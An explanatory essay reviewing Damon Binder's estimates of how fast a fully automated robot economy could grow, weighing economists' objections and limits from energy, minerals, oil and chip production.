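Economists often use the Ramsey model to describe the choice between consuming and investing. In it, the economy grows at (*g* − *ρ*)/*η*, where *g* is the maximum growth rate. Impatience, *ρ*, includes the fear that war or another disaster will destroy the investment. The term *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and most estimates lie between 1 and 2. With *η* = 2 and hardly any impatience, growth is about half the maximum. Binder's illustration starts from 0.59 per year, his round-the-clock rate after allowing for lags and more expensive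 mining and energy. Consumption lowers this to 0.32, so the economy doubles every 2.2 years.

He thinks that rivalry would push reinvestment higher than the model suggests. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, both able to grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first is more than twice as large after two years. A government that fears its neighbour would therefore have a reason to reinvest more. Firms that compete for markets have a similar motive, but they won't build more factories if they can't sell what their existing ones make.

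Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand might last for quite a while. But that is only three or four doublings, and many of the people who want those goods would have no wages to buy them if robots had taken their jobs. Beyond that point, rapid growth would depend on governments or owners who want more industrial capacity for its own sake, for example to build weapons. An arms race makes full reinvestment plausible, but a prosperous and peaceful economy would probably grow well below the maximum rate.

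### What dollar averages can hide

Measuring everything in 2017 dollars should not distort the calculated growth rate. If the price of steel doubled, steelmakers would need half as much coal and machinery for each dollar of steel, but every buyer would need twice as many dollars' worth of steel. The two changes cancel out, so the growth rate stays the same. The calculation is wrong only if the physical production methods differ from those the tables imply.

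One such difference is the age of the equipment. Binder values capital using official figures that subtract depreciation. A machine that has lost half its value on paper may still work almost as well as a new one, but a new factory has to buy its machines at full price. Suppose the average asset has lost 40% of its value and still works like new. The economy in the small example would then need 2.67 units of capital instead of 1.6 for each unit of machines, and its doubling time would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years. The true correction is probably smaller, because some of the lost value reflects real wear and newer machines often do more than the ones they replace.

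Industry averages can mislead too. If an industry sells equal amounts of two products, one of which needs 20 cents of capital for each dollar of yearly output and the other $1.80, the table shows an average of $1. A robot economy that needs only the second product would need almost twice as much capital as the table suggests. The data list 398 industries, but the figures for total capital per dollar of output cover only about 70 broader groups, so two quite different kinds of machinery can have the same entry.

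The estimate can also be too low. When Binder used a coarser table with 45 industries and somewhat different capital data, the American growth rate was 0.54 instead of 0.61. He attributes the gap to averaging, which hides industries that could grow unusually fast. More detail might raise the estimate again, or it might lower it by revealing a product that nobody can make quickly. We can't tell which from the present tables.

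Production of planetary reducers, one of the scarcest robot parts, could probably keep up with an economy that doubles every year. Denain and Rivière find it plausible that reducer production could double three to five times in about three years. Computer chip production would be harder to expand that fast because the factories take so long to build.

The growth rate also applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that the United States makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and raw metal. Even with perfect robots, its economy couldn't immediately start doubling every year.

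## How long the change from today's economy would take

An economy growing at the maximum rate would put about 17% of its output into machinery. The American economy puts in about 1%, so machinery production would have to grow about 15-fold, or double four times, just to reach that share in an economy of the same size. Construction and metal production would have to grow too. Much of the existing economy makes things that don't help it expand, such as restaurant meals and medical care.

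In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Damon Binder estimates how long this change would take once machines can do every job that production requires, leaving out the years before that. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots, though AI could design the robots and manage the workers.

### A small automated sector in a large economy

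In Binder's simplest model, investors build an automated sector next to the ordinary economy. The ordinary economy produces *Y* a year, and a share *f* of this goes into the new sector as machines and buildings. The sector also reinvests everything it makes, so its capital *K* grows by itself at the von Neumann growth rate *g*:

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *fY*

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after *t* years is

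*K* = (*fY*/*g*) · (exp(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the ordinary economy. If each unit of yearly output takes *k* units of capital, this happens when *K* = *kY*, which gives a time of

*T* = (1/*g*) · ln(1 + *kg*/*f*)

About 13% of American GDP goes into buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder treats this as a rough upper limit for *f*. He finds that output would double in about five years at 13%, and in about twelve years if investors put in only 0.1%. With *k* = 3, the formula gives these times in years:

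| Share of GDP invested | *g* = 0.3 | *g* = 0.6 | *g* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 15 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 23 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

The growth rate affects the timing much more than the initial investment does. Halving the investment delays the change by only about one doubling time of the automated sector, or a little over a year at *g* = 0.6. A few rich companies could therefore start the process without support from the rest of the economy, and they would be years rather than decades behind a national effort.

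The 13% is optimistic because it leaves the ordinary economy no resources to replace its own worn-out buildings and machines. At 5%, doubling takes six years. But the formula also underestimates the sector's output. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year makes 60 cents of new capital for each dollar of capital it already has, while *k* = 3 implies only 33 cents of output. Using 60 cents would shorten the 4.5 years to 3.6.

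A bigger weakness is that the formula treats all investment as interchangeable. Construction companies can't immediately start making machine tools, and the few companies that already make them can't suddenly fill ten times as many orders.

### Industry by industry

Binder's larger model follows 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides how much each industry produces and what new capital to build, but no industry can produce more than its existing capital allows. Consumption stays at today's level, so living standards don't fall. Foreign trade also stays the same.

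Over a long period, the fastest way for a planner to get more of almost any product, whether electricity or shoes, is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to that product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey similarly saves time by taking the motorway, even if it isn't the most direct road.

Machinery and metal production double within months in this model, because they start so small. Electricity and other utilities take longest, since the economy already uses a lot of energy and power stations need a great deal of capital. Binder considers utilities the best single measure of the economy's size, because every industry needs energy. This is how many years their output takes to grow if new capital is productive at once:

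| | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, factories run as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at expected cost, factories run as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at expected cost, factories run round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The cost of the robots again makes little difference, while running factories at night nearly halves the time to the first doubling. The third doubling takes only 1.1 to 1.5 years, close to the maximum rate, because by then the economy has roughly the right mix of industries.

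With factories running round the clock, the number of robots rises from almost none to over 20 million around the fourth year and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. If each robot does the work of four employees, as Binder assumes, 20 million would do the work of 80 million people. He finds the early part of this path broadly comparable to Epoch AI's estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. But that estimate covers only the first few years, so it doesn't support the later rise to hundreds of millions. Binder's 71 industries are also too broad to reveal a shortage of one part, such as a gearbox.

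### Construction delays and consumption

New factories don't open at once, and people would probably want some of the extra output for themselves. Binder therefore combines different construction lags with different limits on reinvestment. Each cell shows the years until utilities have doubled, followed by the years until they have doubled again, with factories running round the clock:

| Share of output reinvested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
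|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | 2.4, 3.8 | 4.1, 6.0 | 5.6, 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6, 4.5 | 4.3, 6.6 | 5.8, 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, 6.6 | 5.3, 8.5 | 6.7, over 10 |

Binder regards four to five years as the most plausible time for the first doubling. With 50% reinvestment and a half-year lag, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. A half-year lag roughly corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. If factories take two years, as many do now, the last column gives the better estimate.

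Reinvesting more than about 70% brings almost no benefit, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Even at 20%, close to what Americans reinvest now, utilities double in under six years if there is no lag.

Binder finds that taking existing buildings and machines apart for reuse would save the planner a few months at most, even though the United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets. Kokotajlo and Lifland's note to *AI 2027* describes the young robot economy taking the human one apart in this way, but people need most of these assets to maintain their living standards, and a house is of little use for building a factory. A government willing to let living standards fall could free up more, though in Binder's model postponing purchases of durable goods makes hardly any difference.

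A real economy also has no planner. Binder expects investors to outbid each other for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories than before while the boom lasted. Investors would need time to recognise the opportunity, and some would build the wrong things, which the planner never does. The first robot construction crews would probably be slow. But the economy may already have shifted towards machinery and automation by the time AI can do every job, which would shorten the change.

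### Why many economists expect little extra growth

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity over the next decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the midpoint of his GDP estimates at 1.25% over ten years, or about 0.12% a year. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 points a year to productivity growth, at least seven times his estimate.

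Binder objects that Acemoglu's estimate in effect freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years. The objection holds whether or not full automation ever happens, because AI has already improved a lot since 2023. But correcting the estimate doesn't lead to yearly doubling, because Acemoglu was estimating the effect of AI on an economy that still depends on human workers, while Binder's calculation begins after that dependence has ended.

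A more general argument for slow growth concerns "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost while the output of all other tasks stayed the same. If the automated tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP, total output is multiplied by

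(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

The elasticity *σ* measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and other values give very different results:

| Tasks automated without limit | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All mental work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
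| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With their preferred value, unlimited free mental work raises output by only 19%. This calculation leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs, doubling the number of people there without any extra machinery, the same method would give a gain of about 48%. That would still be a one-time gain, far short of an industrial explosion.

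History seems to support the argument. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a period that includes the arrival of electrification, engines, antibiotics and computers. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's estimate that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Its users are not 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

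Binder replies that no earlier technology could manufacture workers. People still had to use faster computers and mine the copper for them. If robots can do all the physical work in heavy industry, they remove the last weak link there, and the value of *σ* no longer matters. But this reply depends entirely on full automation. If robots did 95% of the work and the displaced workers couldn't learn the rest, the third row of the table would apply, and growth could stop once output reached 3.6 times today's level.

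### Where the models agree

Economists who stress weak links accept that these bottlenecks could disappear. Jones and Tonetti build on a 2019 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, who warned that bottlenecks might limit AI's effect but also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

Jones and Tonetti run their model with two rates of improvement in machines. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across American business since 1950, by 3.6 percentage points a year, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration (another version of the paper gives 19%). If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, by 9.5 points a year, growth approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require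 people.

The slow case depends on ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly industries automated their tasks in the past. If the true speed was half the estimate, the 3.6 points fall to 0.1. The slow case is therefore a less firm projection from the past than it appears, though this doesn't make rapid growth more likely.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that the model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, whereas companies would have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. Directed research of this kind could speed up the transition even while people still do many jobs. He also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose number grows with investment. These workers would relieve the shortage of human labour only in the tasks they can do. Coey admits that it's much easier to suggest such changes to the model than to build them in.

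Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, revised in 2025, compare many such models and find that fully automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. In the simplest case, output is

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

where *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers and *B* is what each worker produces. The term *A* is how many new machines one machine can make in a year. Because machines can do without workers, reinvested output makes more machines, which make more output. Growth is exponential even if *A* never improves. Automating research alone has a less certain effect. It may speed up growth if many AI systems can usefully do research in parallel, but basic limits on the research process could still hold growth back.

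Their result also helps to explain why Binder, who counts only physical output, and the economists, who mostly measure GDP, seem to disagree so much. The stock of machines can grow quickly even if machines replace people only in making capital goods. Consumption can grow slowly at the same time if consumer goods and services still require human labour. An economy could therefore double its steel production every year or two while GDP grew much more slowly.

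In Trammell and Korinek's models, natural resources limit how much full automation raises long-run growth, but the increase is still large. If land and other fixed resources account for 5% of output, growth rises more than tenfold. With technology improving by 1% a year, for example, it would rise from about 1.5% to 20% a year, which is very fast by historical standards but well below Binder's rates.

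Other estimates that assume full replacement of workers are lower still. RAND simulated one scenario in which AI only assists people and another in which it can replace them completely. GDP grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster in the second, with a median difference of 2.6. Assuming that AI can do every job does not by itself lead to a doubling every year. The forecast also depends on the model's assumptions about how machines can multiply and on its definition of output.

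### Slow adoption, regulation and lack of customers

Even if machines could do every job, companies might take years to adopt them. Binder calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. He thinks AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, because they could adapt to existing jobs. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks haven't appeared so far.

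That is a fair description of software. Robots have spread more slowly, and the chairman of ZhaoFeng, the bearing maker, found that he couldn't simply unpack them and switch them on. An AI that could do everything a skilled worker does would avoid most of those problems, so Binder's comparison with skilled labourers assumes something close to full automation. A four-year delay would double the time from AGI to the first doubling of output. That is a big difference for a government deciding how to respond, even though the delay may be small compared with the uncertainty about AGI.

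Regulation could slow construction more directly, by limiting where companies may build or which jobs robots may do. Binder argues that competition would discourage such limits. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state, and if the United States held back while China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. A worldwide ban would have to stop every country from importing or developing the machines, and each country would be tempted to break it because the gain would be so large.

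The temptation depends on the machines working without people. If automated factories gave only a modest advantage, a country could keep strict rules for much longer. The argument also depends on a permissive country being able to get what it needs. A small state that welcomed robot factories would still have to import chips, magnets and machine tools, and the few countries that make them could refuse to sell. Partial regulation is easier still, since slow permits alone could delay every factory by a year or more, and the table of lags shows how much that matters.

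Lack of demand is less of a problem at the start than later. In Binder's model with fixed consumption, investment passes 60% of output in the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, so the factories' main customers are other new factories. If consumption grows at more realistic rates, investment still has to take about 40 to 50% of output in the first few years. Investors would spend that much only if they expected someone to buy the final products. Full automation strengthens this objection, because people without wages could buy them only if they owned shares in the factories or received money from the state. Binder's model most closely describes an economy in which a government keeps ordering weapons or more industry.

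### Possible or likely

When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, he commented that the analysis gives very little information about how likely an industrial explosion is. The same is true of the slower forecasts. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about how many tasks machines can never do, which they chose to illustrate different futures. In their slow case, all three give almost the same growth for the next 75 years, although one eventually leads to explosive growth and another to near-stagnation. Past growth therefore can't show which assumption is right.

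Trammell and Korinek do not give probabilities for particular scenarios, but they argue that rapid growth will probably come at some point. If machines that can do all work are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. That could take a very long time, and the argument does not establish whether such machines will exist in the 2030s.

People who do give probabilities rely on their own judgement. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, an earlier debate about AI and growth, one participant thought there was about an 80% chance of AI matching human abilities this century. He gave a 65% chance that growth would rise at least tenfold for a decade or more once AI had automated the vast majority of tasks. Multiplying the two gives about 52%, though his opponent disagreed with the 65%. A tenfold rise would bring growth to only about 20 to 30% a year, so even the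 optimist's forecast was for much slower growth than Binder's yearly doubling.

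## Energy, minerals, computer chips and the upper limits on speed

Even if machines did every job, factories would still need energy, metal and computer chips. Damon Binder bases his growth estimates on the accounts of American industry in 2017, when mines had fairly good ores and most energy came from fossil fuels. Those conditions would not last long in an economy that doubled every year.

### Energy payback time

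The energy payback time of a power source is how long it has to run to produce as much energy as it took to build. It caps growth because the energy has to go in first. Suppose solar panels have a payback time of *T* years and all their output goes into making more panels. Each panel then supplies enough energy for 1/*T* new panels a year, so the stock can't grow faster than

*g* = 1/*T*

With a payback time of two years, the growth rate *g* is at most 0.5 a year and doubling takes at least 1.4 years, even if robots, steel and land are free.

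Binder applies the same idea to whole sectors. He calculates how long a sector has to run to make as much of its own product as goes into a second set of its equipment, including what suppliers use. He does this for the present American economy with robots in place of workers, and for one that runs entirely on electricity from solar farms:

| Sector | Payback time, present energy sources | Highest possible growth per year | Payback time, solar power | Highest possible growth per year |
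|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 9.0 | 4 days | 89 |
| Electric power | 30 days | 12.3 | 1.6 years | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 12.6 | 29 days | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 20 | 19 days | 19 |
| Computing | 10 days | 36 | 10 days | 36 |
| Whole economy | – | 1.15 | – | 0.48 |

With present energy sources, no single sector comes close to limiting growth on its own. The lowest ceiling for any sector is 9.0 a year, about eight times the maximum for the whole economy, which is lower because all the sectors have to grow together. With solar power, electricity generation alone caps growth at 0.64 a year, and the economy's shortest possible doubling time rises from 7 months to 17, not counting construction lags.

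The payback time of electric power rises so much partly because building a power station today takes little electricity, since coal smelts the steel and diesel moves it. In an all-solar economy, panels have to supply all of this energy, including what is needed to make more panels.

Independent studies that add up the energy used to make each component find payback times of around a year for today's power sources, including silicon panels in large solar farms. That is reasonably close to Binder's 1.6 years, given that he works from tables in dollars. But many of these studies credit a panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. If the station turns a third of its heat into electricity, this cuts the apparent payback time to a third. For an economy with no such power stations, the electricity delivered is the better measure.

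*The AI Industrial Explosion* also contains an earlier calculation, based on projected costs, that replaces the whole grid with one power source at a time. With fossil fuels at present costs, the economy in that calculation doubles in 11 months. The alternatives give these doubling times, in months:

| Power source | At 2023 costs | At 2030 costs | At 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without batteries | 14 | 12 | 11 |
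| Solar with four hours of batteries | 22 | 18 | 17 |
| Wind | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Nuclear | 17 | 17 | 16 |

The first row is too optimistic because all these figures assume that factories run at night. Binder accepts that four hours of batteries don't last a night either. The two calculations also give different results for solar panels without batteries, which add only three months to the doubling time here but ten months in the payback calculation. The delay from switching to solar is therefore one of the less certain numbers in his work. He expects an electrified economy with today's production costs to double in closer to two years than one.

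Even if energy were completely free, the maximum growth rate with present methods would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because the economy would still have to copy its steelworks and machine-tool factories.

### Poorer ores and less oil

Mining companies tend to work the best deposits first, so later they have to dig up and crush more rock for each ton of metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats this as an increase in the capital that a mine or well needs for the same output. Starting from a doubling time of 11 months, the increase has these effects:

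| Capital needed per unit extracted | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | Iron, gold, silver and other ores | Oil and gas | All mining and drilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 11 months | 11 months | 11 months | 12 months |
| 5 times | 11 months | 11 months | 14 months | 17 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 12 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| 20 times | 11 months | 13 months | 36 months | 50 months |

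Metals make little difference because mining is a small part of the economy, about 1% of output according to Binder. Iron, which a fast-growing economy would use most, is also plentiful. Even with output ten times as high, iron mines would need only about 1.4 times as much capital per ton.

Copper is more of a problem. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Halving this percentage, called the grade, means processing twice as much rock for each tonne of copper, which takes roughly twice the capital. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so an economy with twice as many buildings and machines would need about that much again. Binder estimates that the grade would then fall to 0.37% and each tonne would take 1.4 times as much capital as it does now. Each tonne would take twice as much capital if the economy grew to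 five times its current size, and 3.3 times as much if it grew to ten times.

The last figure is doubtful. Ten times today's stock would contain about 8 billion tonnes of copper, but estimates of the world's resources, including undiscovered deposits, are only 5 to 6 billion. A geological barrier is also thought to exist at a grade of about 0.1%, below which copper no longer forms separate mineral grains and its atoms are scattered through ordinary rock. Extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

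Long before that, manufacturers would probably switch to aluminium, which most overhead power lines already use. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current but weighs half as much. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large, which is acceptable in a pump but awkward in a robot's wrist.

Binder's method assumes that more capital can always buy more metal, which is a poor assumption for by-products such as cobalt. Almost all cobalt comes from copper and nickel mines, so its supply can't simply follow demand. Manufacturers now make many batteries without cobalt, but the rare earths in strong magnets are harder to replace.

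Oil will run short sooner because people burn most of it. They have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Binder estimates that about 500 billion barrels went into building the world's present stock of capital. At that rate, the remaining oil would be enough to build three more, so it would run out when the economy was four times as large as today.

But the economy would also use oil for transport and chemicals while it was building. Binder estimates that a second stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels in total. At that rate, the oil would run out when the economy was 2.5 to 3 times its present size. An economy doubling every year would reach that size in about a year and a half. This is why he gives a limit of fourfold growth in one place and about twofold in another.

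Natural gas would last until the economy was 8 to 10 times as large, and coal much longer. Industry can turn both into liquid fuel. The main reason to stop burning them would be the damage to the climate, so a government in an arms race might accept that damage and keep burning coal to grow faster.

### Could chip factories keep up?

A factory for the most advanced chips costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It puts thin silicon discs called wafers through thousands of steps, then cuts them into chips. Stanford University's *Semiconductors* (2025) stresses that this requires extensive process engineering and very clean air.

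One engineer who develops AI for a chip plant estimates that if AI could suddenly do all office work at ten times human speed, the output of advanced chips would grow by about 17 to 18% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14%. At that rate, output would still take more than four years to double, compared with a little over five without the AI. The engineer thinks capable humanoid robots would hardly change this.

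The first reason is equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns. By the engineer's figures, it makes about 65 a year. Each costs around $300 million and arrives 12 to 18 months after the order. Building one and setting it up in a factory takes seven to nine months, and ASML's suppliers need time to grind more lenses and mirrors.

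New plants also need time to raise their yield, the share of chips that work. Engineers run wafers through the whole process, look for defects, change the settings and try again. This takes one to two years for the most advanced chips. AI could analyse the defects much faster, but a single wafer can spend months in production, and a change at step 50 may not cause a defect until step 350. Current simulations can't replace these trials. Robots would help little with running the plant because machines already do nearly everything there except repairs.

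These are good reasons to expect slow growth for two or three years, since most of the machines for that period are already on order. They are less convincing after that, because ASML and its suppliers could build more factories too, and robots could do much of the work. The engineer also admits that the 20 to 30% figure is a guess from experience.

Binder doubts that chips would hold back an economy that had already adapted to fast growth. In his model, data centres make up only 0.5% of that economy's output, so it could afford far more chip plants than it needed. If chip plants took longer to build than other factories, investors could start more of them earlier. Much of a robot's electronics, such as its motor-control chips, can also be older types made without ASML's most advanced machines.

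A critic of Binder's estimate replied that money might not be enough to expand such a complex industry so quickly. The shortage might also appear late, for instance after the economy had doubled four times. Binder conceded that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that the broad sectors he used could hide a bottleneck.

A calculation supports Binder for the long run. If the economy doubles every year and a chip plant takes three years from start to full output, the industry has to start eight plants for every one that comes into full use. That is expensive but possible for a sector that makes up a small share of the economy. The early years are harder, because the plants needed in the third year would have to be under construction before the boom began.

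The number of chips also depends on how much computing each robot needs. Controlling 20 million robots day and night would take about 5 million high-end AI chips at Binder's central estimate, and 500 million at the upper end of the range he cites. Older chips could do some of this work, but they need more silicon and electricity for the same amount of computing.

### Computing power and wafers

Figures for AI computing seem to contradict the forecast of slow growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold.

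But computing power can rise much faster than the number of wafers. If the output of advanced wafers grows by 14% a year and new AI computing power grows by 150%, most of the increase has to come from getting more computing out of each wafer and using a larger share of wafers for AI. That share can't grow much further once nearly all advanced wafers go to AI.

The total computing power available from AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production*. This doesn't show how fast chip factories can multiply, because some of the growth can come from more powerful chips. If a company sold 50% more AI chips than the year before and their combined computing power tripled, the average chip would have become twice as powerful.

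Besides lithography, AI chip production depends on fast memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies these two, rather than the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks in 2025. Packaging plants may be easier to expand than factories for advanced processors, but memory is also made in chip factories, which take a long time to build. More powerful chips can help a company that needs better robot control, but a company whose robots each need six motor controllers still has to get six more chips for every extra robot.

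### Learning by making more

So far the technology has stayed roughly the same. In practice, manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of a product. A learning curve describes how far its cost falls each time production doubles. Forethought collected such curves from other industries:

| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer hardware and similar products | 1–2.5 |
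| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Economy as a whole | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

The only figure for robots, one doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish its data. Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled, because the same industry can make twice as many robots if each takes half as much effort.

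The range from one to five makes an enormous difference. Suppose robots at first double in a year and the growth rate then rises smoothly along the curve. This is what it would take to reach a doubling time of two weeks:

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Increase in the number of robots | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 times | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 18,000 times | 4.2 years |
| 5 | 12 million times | 6.9 years |

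With 100,000 humanoids at the start, the last row would end with more than a trillion. Extending any of these curves soon gives an infinite number of robots, so something has to stop the acceleration before then.

Forethought estimated how many robots the Earth's energy supply could support. If 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth powered robots as efficient as the human body, there could be 100 trillion of them. By then, the doubling time would have fallen to a few hours on the average learning curve and to less than a second on the fastest. A doubling time of less than a second is absurd for machines made of steel, which suggests that the method fails well before robots reach the energy limit. Binder assumes that a robot uses about ten times as much power as a human body, which would cut the possible number to 10 trillion.

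Halving the cost of robots doubles the growth rate only if factories, mines and power stations become cheaper at the same pace. Forethought acknowledges that one kind of capital with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest. In Binder's fast-growing economy, robots make up only 1.4% of output, so cheaper robots alone would do very little to speed up growth. Falling costs also don't automatically shorten construction lags. Learning curves make some acceleration likely, but they are a poor guide to how far it could go.

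### Solar equipment built to last a year

Binder takes a different approach to the upper limit, asking how quickly a power system designed for fast growth could generate as much energy as it took to build. Most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to help it survive outdoors for decades. That durability is mostly wasted in a fast-growing economy, so Binder, with help from Claude, designed a system to last one year.

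The panel is a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick, which a machine rolls out over the ground and staples down. It contains two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light well even when very thin. A square metre weighs 100 grams, takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts at a sunny site. At that rate, it takes about 1.2 days to generate the energy used to make it.

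Moving and storing the power costs much more than collecting it:

| Distance to the user | Payback time without storage | Payback time with storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days |

On long power lines, batteries made with cheap iron ore save energy overall, even though they return only about 55% of the energy they receive. Without them, the line has to be thick enough for the midday peak and carries nothing at night.

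These payback times cover the power system itself but not the factories that make its parts. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes as much energy to build as goes into its products in 16 days. If the cell runs for years, this hardly matters. In an economy growing at a rate *g*, however, the average machine is only 1/*g* old, so it has had little time to earn back its cost. The payback time therefore rises with the growth rate, and the limit becomes

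*g*(*T* + *Sg*) = 1

where *T* is the payback time without factories and *S* measures how much energy the factories take to build. For the 1,000-kilometre system with storage, *T* is 10.4 days and *S* is 154 days squared. Solving for *g* gives about 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Time for processing materials and building the factories raises it to 16 days.

In other versions of the system, the doubling time is 9 to 23 days. It stays between about ten days and a month even if every step in the supply chain includes up to 12 days of transport and waiting. With factories as heavy as today's, it would be 32 days before counting those delays, so the result doesn't depend much on factory design.

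It depends more on parts that nobody has yet made at scale. The panels would have to survive a year outdoors, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Claude also estimated that most of the factories would take two to three weeks to build, though no one builds an aluminium smelter that fast today.

Even if all of this worked and energy did not prevent the economy from doubling in a few weeks, any other sector still could. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips. If the economy doubled every 16 days and advanced chips still took about 90 days to make, a chip plant would have to start nearly 50 wafers for each one it finished. If AI cut production to 30 days, the plant would still have to start almost four.

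Such growth couldn't last long either. The world uses about 18 terawatts (trillion watts) of power. Covering all the land with these panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings more than current use. At 16 days each, those doublings would take less than five months. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the perovskite layers contain, would run out before output reached 100 terawatts. Seawater could supply more iodine, and a different design might avoid caesium, but both would take time to develop.

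### Flies, rats and very small machines

Forethought also compares robots with animals that have brains. It considers bacteria too simple a comparison, because a self-copying system that is useful to people must also respond to its surroundings and build complex machines. In ideal conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that days or weeks is a reasonable guess for the fastest that a robot population could ever double.

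The comparison with flies and rats is weaker than it seems, because they eat food that other organisms have made, which supplies them with energy and complex molecules. A robot factory would also double quickly if someone delivered finished motors and chips. Algae are a fairer comparison, since they need little more than light, water, air and minerals, and the fastest double in a couple of hours. But algae don't make steel or supply electricity to others. Binder's range of ten days to a month falls between the doubling times of flies and rats only by coincidence, since it is based on the energy needed to make aluminium and plastic.

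Organisms grow so fast partly because they are small, and small size might help machines too. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an engineer who had designed a self-copying machine shop on paper, estimated that most industrial processes run five times as fast when everything is one-fifth the size. A miniature shop that ran around the clock with less durable equipment would double in about five weeks, and could later build full-size machines. But each miniature product would weigh 1/125 as much as a full-size one, and ovens and electric motors don't speed up in proportion. The shop would also need tiny bearings and chips, which it would probably have to buy.

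Nanotechnology, the speculative last stage of Forethought's scenario, would take this to the extreme by using machines on the scale of molecules. Binder argues that even nanotechnology would take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it over long distances, because batteries and cables would still need material. If it could do everything where the sunlight fell, he can't rule out energy production doubling in several days. That figure accounts for the energy such machines would need, but not for whether anyone could make them work.

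## From robot factories to military robots

A state whose industry doubled every year could use the new capacity to build weapons as well as more factories. Armies already use huge numbers of robots, but human workers build them in ordinary factories. The best evidence on how military robots are produced and used at this scale comes from the war in Ukraine.

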